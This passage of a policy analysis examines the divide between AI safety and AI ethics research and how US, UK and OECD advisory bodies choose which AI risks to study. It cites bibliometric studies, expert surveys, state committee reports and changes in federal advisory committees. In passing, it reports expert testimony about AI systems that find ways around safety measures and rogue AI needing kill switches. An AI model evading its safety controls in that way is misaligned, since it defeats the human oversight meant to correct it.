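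A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how much a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it only cites it in passing, 3 if it discusses it in substance, and 4 if the other field is its central topic. Integration measures how much a paper combines the two fields' concerns, from working entirely within one field (1) to offering a method or proposal that serves both (4). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

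| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The total of 3,536 excludes 19 papers that had no full text online. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argued, for instance, that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where a bridging paper might apply a safety technique to the question of whose values a system should follow. They rarely overlap on engineering. About a fifth of disengaged papers were about making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging papers were.

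A low score shows only that a paper does not address the tension between the fields, so the 95.4% figure is not evidence of mutual hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address that tension, but someone who writes about detecting corrupted training data may have no reason to discuss unfair hiring. Disengaged papers can also cite the other field in passing. Overall, about 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field somewhere.

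The scores are fairly rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Their first judgements gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found those explanations justified, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the later figures are not an independent check. The broad finding would probably hold even if many scores were wrong, because disengaged papers outnumber the rest by about twenty to one, but the small differences between the rarer modes might not.

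Co-authorship is another measure of the distance between the fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. Five steps through the network connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

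The separation is real, but the comparison with shuffled labels suggests it is moderate. Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone, rather than from anything particular to safety and ethics.

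Classified by keyword, 51% of the repeat authors counted as mixed, so the data don't show that most researchers keep strictly to one field. But a single keyword from the other field's list can make a paper mixed, which exaggerates how many people work in both. The size of each field also depends on how it is defined. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro counted about twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, partly because they left robustness and explainability out of safety.

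None of these three studies examined funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields, but they left those factors out of their analysis. Crowding out in research is most plausible in funding, because a foundation with a fixed budget cannot give the same money to both fields. How often the fields cite each other does not show whether they compete for that money.

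### Putting both kinds of risk on one scale

A large survey of experts gives some reason to doubt that people can sort AI risks into present harms and future risks, as the crowding-out argument assumes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, corporate risk managers, academics and government policymakers, according to the project's own page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

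For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts rated five risks as most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Average scores for these five fell only from 3.49 to 3.44, so their exact order means little. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%.

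The experts also considered a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards. They estimated that five risks would still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. Their estimate for AI systems that pursue their own goals fell to 9%. Someone who wanted to work on the risks that remained high despite safeguards would therefore take up causes from both sides of the dispute.

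The severity ratings are not fully comparable across risks, because experts rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise. Each group may have been unusually worried about its own subject. The groups also differed in size, with 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm and 163 in lack of transparency. The order changed when Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked twentieth for severity but eighth as a concern.

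The scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that killed two million people would score the same as one that killed everybody, although the main argument for putting future risks first is that extinction is far worse than any other catastrophe. The five-year horizon leaves out anything expected later. People who prioritise present harms could object too, because the scale rates worldwide oppression and a $100 billion loss as equally severe. That is a moral judgement, and surveying experts cannot settle it.

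The percentages also do not add up to an overall forecast. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they did not ask about the combined probability and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. They also did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost, so a government could not use the ratings alone to decide where extra spending would do the most good.

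### Governments' agendas

There is very little direct evidence on whether governments neglect one set of risks because they attend to the other. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against simple distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it.

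Silva and Oduro assert that AI safety has shifted political attention away from present harms in the United States and abroad, but they measured conference papers, not political attention. They also point to frontier developers' safety frameworks, most of which set no threshold at which discriminatory harm would trigger action. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. The missing thresholds would matter wherever a law relied on such frameworks, but they are evidence about the priorities of companies rather than governments.

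Official documents differ in the risks they emphasize. The US state committee reports examined in *Regulating AI* (2026) gave no attention to AI systems that pursue their own goals, so concern about losing control does not dominate every agenda. Researchers also sometimes describe the same document differently. Roytburg and Miller write that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Saeri and colleagues cite the same report for a catalogue of threats that runs from algorithmic bias to loss of control. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a report can list a harm but give it little space.

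A proper test would track the budgets, staff and legislative time given to present harms and to future risks before and after interest in future risks grew, and compare governments where it grew with similar ones where it did not. Even then, a cut to anti-discrimination work might come from a change of government or a general dislike of regulation. Alarm about AI could also lead a legislature to spend more on both. The mandates that governments give their expert groups cannot settle the question, but they show which risks officials wanted examined and which they left out.

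## How the mandate decides which risks a group studies

A government can steer an expert group away from a risk by asking it about something else. If officials ask how AI could improve public services, the members will probably study privacy and biased decisions, because those are common problems in such services. If officials ask about the most capable models, the members are more likely to study weapons and loss of control. US states are a good place to look for this effect because 31 of them set up AI committees, most within a few years of each other.

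### What the states asked for

For *Regulating AI*, Nino Migineishvili and colleagues searched for a committee in every state, using 64 combinations of search terms. Of the 31 states with a committee, 18 had published a report. The reports are 5 to 100 pages long, and all date from 2023 or later except Vermont's, which is from 2020.

The researchers first recorded why each state wanted a committee, counting only reasons that a report gave as a mission or goal. Fifteen reports mentioned responsible governance, eleven mentioned economic growth and ten mentioned better government operations, and each report gave two reasons on average. Wisconsin set up a task force on the workforce to "understand, adapt, and capitalize on" the changes that generative AI would bring. Georgia's Senate committee had to examine current and future uses of AI in the state, and Connecticut's working group had to recommend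 how state government could use AI ethically and equitably. A committee could complete any of these tasks without discussing AI systems that escape human control, although none of the tasks excluded the subject.

To compare benefits with risks, Migineishvili and colleagues divided the reports' contents into nine sectors, such as health and education. For each sector, they scored a report's coverage of benefits as 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantial treatment, such as a whole section or several examples. They scored risks the same way. The highest possible total for either in a sector was 36. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health the totals were 23 and 17, and in agriculture no report mentioned any risk. Across all sectors and states, the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The method may exaggerate the gap, though,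 because the committees tended to describe benefits sector by sector but risks in general terms, and a general warning about bias might earn no points under health or policing.

For those general risks, the researchers used the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. They counted any explicit mention of a risk in a state report, however brief, and compared the share of state reports that mentioned each category with the share of research documents that did.

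| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Inequality and poorer jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
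| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The article's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. The table must be right, since three of 18 reports is 16.7% and no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%.

The risks the committees mentioned fit their tasks better than they fit a general preference for present harms over future risks. The committees mentioned discrimination almost as often as researchers did and jobs slightly more often, but environmental harm less than half as often. The categories in which they matched or exceeded the research are mostly problems that a state agency would face when it bought an AI system, or that a labour department would face when employers bought one.

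Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They chose the repository because its documents classify AI risks, whereas a state committee might spend a few paragraphs on risks in a report about skills. The states are therefore likely to have lower figures in most categories. The zero for AI pursuing its own goals is harder to explain this way, because one sentence in one report would have changed it.

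The sample also leaves out California's 2025 report on frontier models. The researchers stopped searching a state once they had found a committee, and for California they used a 2023 report written under an executive order on generative AI. Adding a nineteenth report could raise the share from zero to only about 5%. The omission is still informative because California produced the two reports about two years apart, and the one on frontier models came from a mandate to study them.

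### A federal committee with too much to choose from

Congress gave the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) a much broader task than most states gave their own groups. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section lists thirteen duties. The first concerns American competitiveness, and several others concern how the government manages its own AI programme. The third covers the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. Congress also wanted advice on displaced workers, legal rights and accountability. It required the members to address one present harm by setting up a subcommittee on law enforcement and advising on bias, including in the use of face recognition.

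With so many duties, the members had to set their own priorities. In their first report (NAIAC, 2023), they concentrated on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international collaboration, and left criminal justice to the new subcommittee. In June 2023 they reorganised their work into nine areas. NIST's list of these includes "Rights-Respecting AI" and the safety of generative and next-generation systems.

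That October the committee took a position on the dispute between the two camps. In its two-sentence *Statement* (2023) on existential risk, NAIAC wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out beneficial opportunities. The members did not deny that the risk exists, and they gave no evidence that anyone was neglecting present harms because of it.

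The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that works on catastrophic risk, interpreted the committee's mandate in the opposite way. Its *NAIAC Public Comment* (18 October 2023) urged the committee to support licences for frontier models, a registry of advanced chips and international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety methods existed. The group later explained that the committee's duty on artificial general intelligence was one reason it wrote.

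The committee had done more work on such risks than its two-sentence statement suggests. NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) on potential future risks, also from October, drew on a public hearing in August. The members described AI systems that find ways around safety measures and the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also reported remedies suggested by experts, including licences for certain systems, "kill switches" for rogue AI, and classified research on accidental loss of control. They noted that experts disagreed about whether any of the risks were existential.

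However, the committee examined some risks without giving much formal advice about them. An archived page from NAIAC (2025) lists both October documents as "non-decisional" papers, separate from the committee's recommendations. None of the nineteen recommendation titles mentions existential risk or artificial general intelligence. Many concern procurement, education, civil rights or public reporting on high-risk uses of AI.

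In 2024 the members tried to influence the mandate of another body, the new US AI Safety Institute. In March the committee heard two panels of experts on what "safety" should mean. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) advised the institute to cover near-term and long-term risks, and harms from simple automated decision systems as well as from frontier models. The members warned that focusing too heavily on any one kind of risk would give an incomplete view of safety. They also reported that evidence for catastrophic risks was still largely speculative, and that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do rather than how people used it or how it affected society. They were therefore partly arguing that the institute should correct an existing imbalance.

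The committee's emphasis changed again in January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office. According to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*, the members approved a draft report on ten issues and presented it as an opportunity for the administration to advance American leadership and competitiveness. Congress had not rewritten the committee's duties, but competitiveness was already the first of them, so the members could adapt to a new president within their mandate.

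### Britain's changing remit

British ministers decided what their expert groups would work on, and changed it several times. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised them since 2019, dealt mainly with research, skills, data and the adoption of AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, as UKTN (2023) reported. The taskforce was a unit inside government, although it soon had an advisory board of outsiders. Its original purpose was similar to the council's. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), ministers described that purpose as helping the UK adopt safe AI, and UKAuthority reported that the taskforce would focus first on public services.

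On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. It defined frontier models as highly capable models whose dangerous abilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". This definition largely determined in advance what the staff would study, since discrimination in hiring, for example, does not threaten global security. The taskforce's advisory board reflected the same focus, with members from AI research and national security. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists seven members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

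Some critics of this focus worked on extreme risks themselves. Whittlestone, who spent much of her time advising government officials, worried in 2023 that British policymakers were neglecting wider social harms. TIME reported that she had encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the international summit Britain was to host that autumn.

The government came closest to replying in November 2023, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, accepted that some risks were already harming people. She called the existence of others "more contentious and polarising", but quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The institute's first evaluations were to cover misuse, effects on society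 (including privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The government likewise promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore every risk from bias to loss of control.

The wider remit had some practical effect. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that it had appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts. The institute still focused on the most advanced AI, however. Its staff could test a leading chatbot for discrimination but had no obvious reason to examine an older program that a local council used to check benefit claims.

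In February 2025 a new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute, and it still had that name in late 2026. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also promised a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

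Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Those assurances are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for evaluation. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Fortune (2025) set the announcement in the context of other leaders' warnings against too much caution about AI.

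Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision more fully in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly). This is a reasonable defence if both teams have the resources they need. But the institute had staff who could test unreleased models, and a funding challenge for fairness projects is not an obvious substitute for such testing.

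With the 2025 change, ministers separated security from rights rather than present harms from future risks. The institute gained a team to study crimes such as fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. Biological weapons stayed in its remit, and Kyle's letter also kept the possibility that danger might come from AI models themselves rather than from people misusing them. The institute no longer covered discrimination and free speech.

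### A group created to look ahead

The OECD devoted one group, the Expert Group on AI Futures, entirely to the future. In its description of the group, the OECD asked members to identify milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, and policies that governments could adopt in response. It also asked them to consider artificial general intelligence, and claimed a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for artificial general intelligence and reduce its risks well in advance. The mandate therefore assumed that preparing for such systems now is worth the effort, which is one of the main points in dispute.

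The futures group's narrow brief was less of a problem than it would have been for a country's only AI committee, because the OECD had separate expert groups on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on computing and the climate. One of these could still take up a present harm that the futures group left out.

The group's members helped draw up a survey of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions, according to the OECD's notes on their second meeting, in September 2023. Each member rated all 131 items from 0 to 10 on two scales. "Importance" combined the size of an effect with its probability. "Actionability" measured how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve over roughly the next 10 to 20 years.

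OECD staff then based their scenarios on items that ranked in the top fifth for importance, about 26 of the 131, and also in the upper half for actionability. The second condition removes any items that members considered vital but very hard to act on, which could include some of the most extreme risks. Several members asked the OECD to make clear that a low score for actionability did not mean low priority. A group can have a mandate to study distant catastrophes and still exclude some of them through its method of selecting risks.

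The group focused on the future, but it still discussed familiar concerns. The undesirable futures that OECD staff presented included AI concentrating power or benefiting only a select few, misuse by malicious actors, and a race between countries that lowers safety standards. The mandate had set the time horizon, but members disagreed about which problems within it mattered most. One member thought debates about broad effects on society should take priority over narrower questions of AI safety, partly because the Global South has different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final goal, but saw work on safety as a way to build governments' ability to regulate. A third thought people were paying too little attention to current and near-term developments compared with longer-term ones.

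### Whether mandates cause the focus

A mandate might direct experts towards certain risks, or it might only record a choice that ministers had already made. The British case gives some support to the second view. In September 2023, as Parallel Parliament records, ministers described the taskforce's new name to Parliament as "explicitly acknowledging" its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. This suggests that the taskforce had turned to frontier risks before its name changed. If Kyle was right that the institute's work would not change in 2025, the new remit also described existing practice. But ministers had an interest in presenting both changes as continuity, so their accounts are weak evidence.

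Even a mandate that at first only records existing priorities can affect what a group studies later. Once the government had excluded bias, a researcher at the institute who proposed a study of discrimination would have had to explain why it belonged there, while one interested in fraud could cite the new team as justification. Hiring and budgets tend to follow these priorities, and they are harder to reverse than a minister's opinion.

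By contrast, Congress set the American committee's mandate in law before ChatGPT existed and before most politicians had an opinion about existential risk, so the duty on artificial general intelligence did not simply reflect what the White House wanted in 2023. The duty also did not determine what the committee did. The members gave the subject some study but devoted no formal recommendation to it, and they changed emphasis between 2023 and 2025 while the statute stayed the same. A mandate with thirteen duties leaves most of the choice to the members, who may look to the current president for guidance.

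The state reports cannot show whether a committee's task determined which risks it discussed. Migineishvili and colleagues did not compare the risks discussed by committees with different tasks, and they found the states' motives too mixed to tell which mattered most. A governor who wants economic growth may ask about growth, appoint business people and invite technology companies to give evidence. Any of these choices could explain why the report has little on weapons. The researchers also took the motives from the reports themselves, and a committee could have described its task to suit its conclusions.

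A better test would compare groups that had similar members but were asked different questions, taking each mandate from the original law or executive order. California's two reports come fairly close to this, but they had different authors, and the technology changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025.

On the present evidence, officials' existing priorities probably explain most of what a mandate contains, and a narrow mandate then keeps the experts to those priorities. A narrow mandate is likely to have the most effect on risks that officials never considered. Kyle had to state publicly that the institute would not focus on bias, so critics could object. No governor had to announce that a task force on jobs or public services would leave out loss of control, because the subject fell outside the task force's question, and so critics had no decision to challenge.

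## How governments choose, ignore and dismiss their advisers

A government can change the advice it receives without changing a group's mandate, by replacing members, leaving seats empty or not calling meetings. The United States offers unusually good evidence of this because federal law sets rules for advisory committees, and the administration that took office in January 2025 soon showed the limits of those rules.

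### What American law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. Agencies must open most meetings to the public and, according to The Fulcrum, publish the details at least 15 days ahead. A committee normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents.

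Courts have sometimes enforced these rules. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, an analysis first published by the journal Nature, describes two cases from early 2026. In January a court ruled against the Energy Department. Its secretary had picked five researchers who disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, and had let them work without public notice. In March a judge temporarily blocked the health secretary's new appointees to the federal vaccine committee because the choices had probably broken the balance rule.

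That rule is hard to apply because it names no professions and sets no quotas. In 2008 a federal appeals court declined to enforce it against a set of trade committees because Congress had given judges no standard for deciding which views the committees should include.

The act also leaves a great deal to the president. It does not protect members from dismissal or oblige anyone to take their advice. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress either what the government will do about it or why it will do nothing. The act covers only groups, so if a business leader telephones the president, nobody has to announce the call, balance it with another view or keep a public record.

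Congress created more than 580 of the current advisory committees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, and agencies cannot close many of these on their own authority. But an agency can stop a committee from working by not appointing anyone to it.

### The closures of 2025

On 19 February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end "unnecessary" advisory committees as part of an effort to shrink the federal bureaucracy. By the end of September the government had closed about 160, or some 15% of the total, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. Earlier administrations had also created about 47 committees a year, more than they closed, whereas this one created six.

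Nature counted only committees that advise science agencies and found that more than 100 had been closed. The health department closed 77, over a quarter of its total, and the National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52. Many of the remaining committees became less open. The health department's committees held 91 public meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

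The White House defended the closures as a way to remove "bureaucratic bloat" and said that redundant committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some critics partly agreed. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to administer advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, told Nature that some committees do outlive their purpose and that governments should review them regularly. But this cannot explain all the closures, because agencies had recommended keeping roughly fifty of the committees, almost a third of those that the administration ended. The savings were also small. A committee on fruit and vegetables, which the Agriculture Department closed to save money, had spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on travel.

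Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar interviewed by Bloomberg Law, found the closures puzzling for a different reason. Conservative presidents have often filled advisory boards with sympathetic experts as a counterweight to career civil servants, and closing the boards gives up that tool. But in September 2025 a White House order, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), renewed nearly two dozen panels that presidents had set up themselves and over which Trump had more direct control.

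### What happened to the AI committees

The Department of Homeland Security set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The board lasted less than a year. Its members included company chiefs such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and civil rights leaders such as Maya Wiley.

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In the memo, the acting secretary cited misused resources. A spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* gave a more political reason, saying the department would not tolerate committees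 that "push agendas" against its security mission or the president's programme. In March, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) formally ended the AI board and seven other bodies.

A letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) conceded that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called mass dismissal without replacements "brash and shortsighted". The Department of Homeland Security did refill one body, the Homeland Security Advisory Council. Its new members included a radio host, the founder of a group called Bikers for Trump, and Rudy Giuliani. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lost his seat in the January dismissals but regained it when the new members were appointed, so the purge did not keep out everyone with business interests.

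The National AI Advisory Committee was harder to close because Congress had created it. Its members also tried to make themselves useful to the new president. In its draft report of January 2025, NAIAC (2025) said it had developed its recommendations to align with the administration's stated priorities, and its footnotes repeatedly cited Trump's orders. The draft credited Trump with signing the committee's founding act in December 2019, but Congress enacted it over his veto on 1 January 2021.

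The members' recommendations were less accommodating to the administration than the way they presented them. They asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models, and for published guidelines on model security. They also wanted help for workers displaced by AI and a White House task force on AI-driven threats to people's personal safety. They said they looked forward to meeting administration officials.

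The committee still exists in law. GAO, Congress's audit office, listed it in *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) among ten federal bodies with a role in overseeing AI or advising on it. In July 2026 NIST was still inviting nominations, and said that members might be asked for advice on topics in the administration's AI Action Plan, including infrastructure and diplomacy. But the committee's page still announced no meetings and had no list of members, which people had to request by email. In this state the committee gives the president no unwelcome advice, and nobody has had to defend a decision to abolish it.

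The government lost some AI advice when it closed committees that were not mainly about AI. One of them advised the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The Fulcrum reported that this committee had been working on AI when its members received notice of the closure on 25 February 2025.

### A council of executives

In January 2025, Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the main committee of outsiders that advises the White House on science. He did not name its first 13 members until March 2026. The month before, Representative Valerie Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress had written to its co-chairs asking for more transparency about the council.

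Only one of the 13 was a university scientist, the physicist John Martinis. The other twelve were current or former company leaders and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Andreessen (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists, two were former chief executives, and the other five were research heads or chief technology officers. Taylor found a similar pattern under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

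The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance. Executives can also be useful advisers, because they know what their companies are building, often before anyone in government does, and do not depend on officials for their careers. Primack and von Hippel valued that kind of independence in the advisers they studied. But the executives are not independent of the industry. Meta develops AI models, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run such models, and a recommendation to slow development would cost all three companies money. A company's head of research has some of the same conflict of interest, but usually knows more of the science and has less of the company's strategy to defend.

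The co-chairs described the council's purpose mostly as technological leadership. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the council would help America lead and win in AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also mentioned challenges new technologies pose for workers.

The council received a large assignment on AI risk in October 2026. Trump had just created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to commission a report from the council. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White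 House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days for its own work, until mid-February 2027.

Discrimination, privacy and jobs are not among the three headings, although "accountability" could cover some present harms if read broadly. The council therefore has to examine several extreme risks, even though most of its members are technology executives, who might be expected to play those risks down. Its advice on model control will be a better test of its independence than its membership list, because Zuckerberg and Brin would be judging how closely the government should supervise companies they lead or founded.

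### The order that a phone call delayed

The council, as a body, played no visible part in the most important federal decision on frontier models in 2026. That spring the White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

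The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system and let China catch up. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, also spoke with Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios' sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

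Sacks had left his White House post in late March (Fortune, 2026), but he still co-chaired the council. Two of the three callers therefore belonged to the president's official science advisory body, yet neither Axios nor Frazier and Rozenshtein mention any advice from the council itself. The callers could each speak for themselves by telephone, but if the council had taken up the draft formally, its members would have had to discuss it together under the law's rules on notice and openness.

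Trump signed an order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a leaked draft, while the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls it scaled back. Both descriptions are fair, because the main provisions survived but the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The calls therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and probably helped to shorten the review, though others also had doubts about it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast-moving race and questioned whether the government had the staff to examine so many models.

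The companies also disagreed among themselves. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted it signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. The president heard several sides, but no procedure ensured that they answered one another's arguments.

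The order moved towards better government testing of advanced models, which the National AI Advisory Committee had asked for in January 2025. This is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because sixteen months had passed and Mythos gave officials a much more pressing reason to act.

### Advisers paid by philanthropists

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was helping to pay for a network of AI policy staff in Washington. Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Some of the money went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries.

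These fellows can affect what legislators and expert advisory groups hear, though they are not such a group themselves. A fellow in a senator's office may draft questions, suggest witnesses for a hearing and summarise the evidence afterwards. Critics told Politico that the network was diverting attention from present harms. They also feared that it would encourage licensing rules that only the largest AI companies could afford to meet. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

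Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what its fellows work on. Supporters of such programmes add that Congress has few technical staff and cannot match industry salaries, so without outside money many offices would depend even more on lobbyists. This is a good argument for having fellows but a weaker one for relying on one donor, because a funder can influence a field through the people it selects without instructing them.

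In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a large research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended the independence of its research. The order required developers of very large models to report safety tests to the government, which matched Open Philanthropy's concerns. It also addressed present harms in long passages on discrimination, workers and privacy.

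That same month Politico described a similar arrangement with different donors. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The defence was also much the same, namely that the association chose the fellows and the companies did not direct them. If that defence is convincing for one set of fellows, it should carry some weight for the other.

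The two kinds of funder still have different motives. A company usually stands to gain or lose money from the rule under discussion. A foundation worried about extinction may have no financial stake, but its staff can be just as sure that they are right, and may spend years funding people who agree with them. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic shows that one funder can have both motives.

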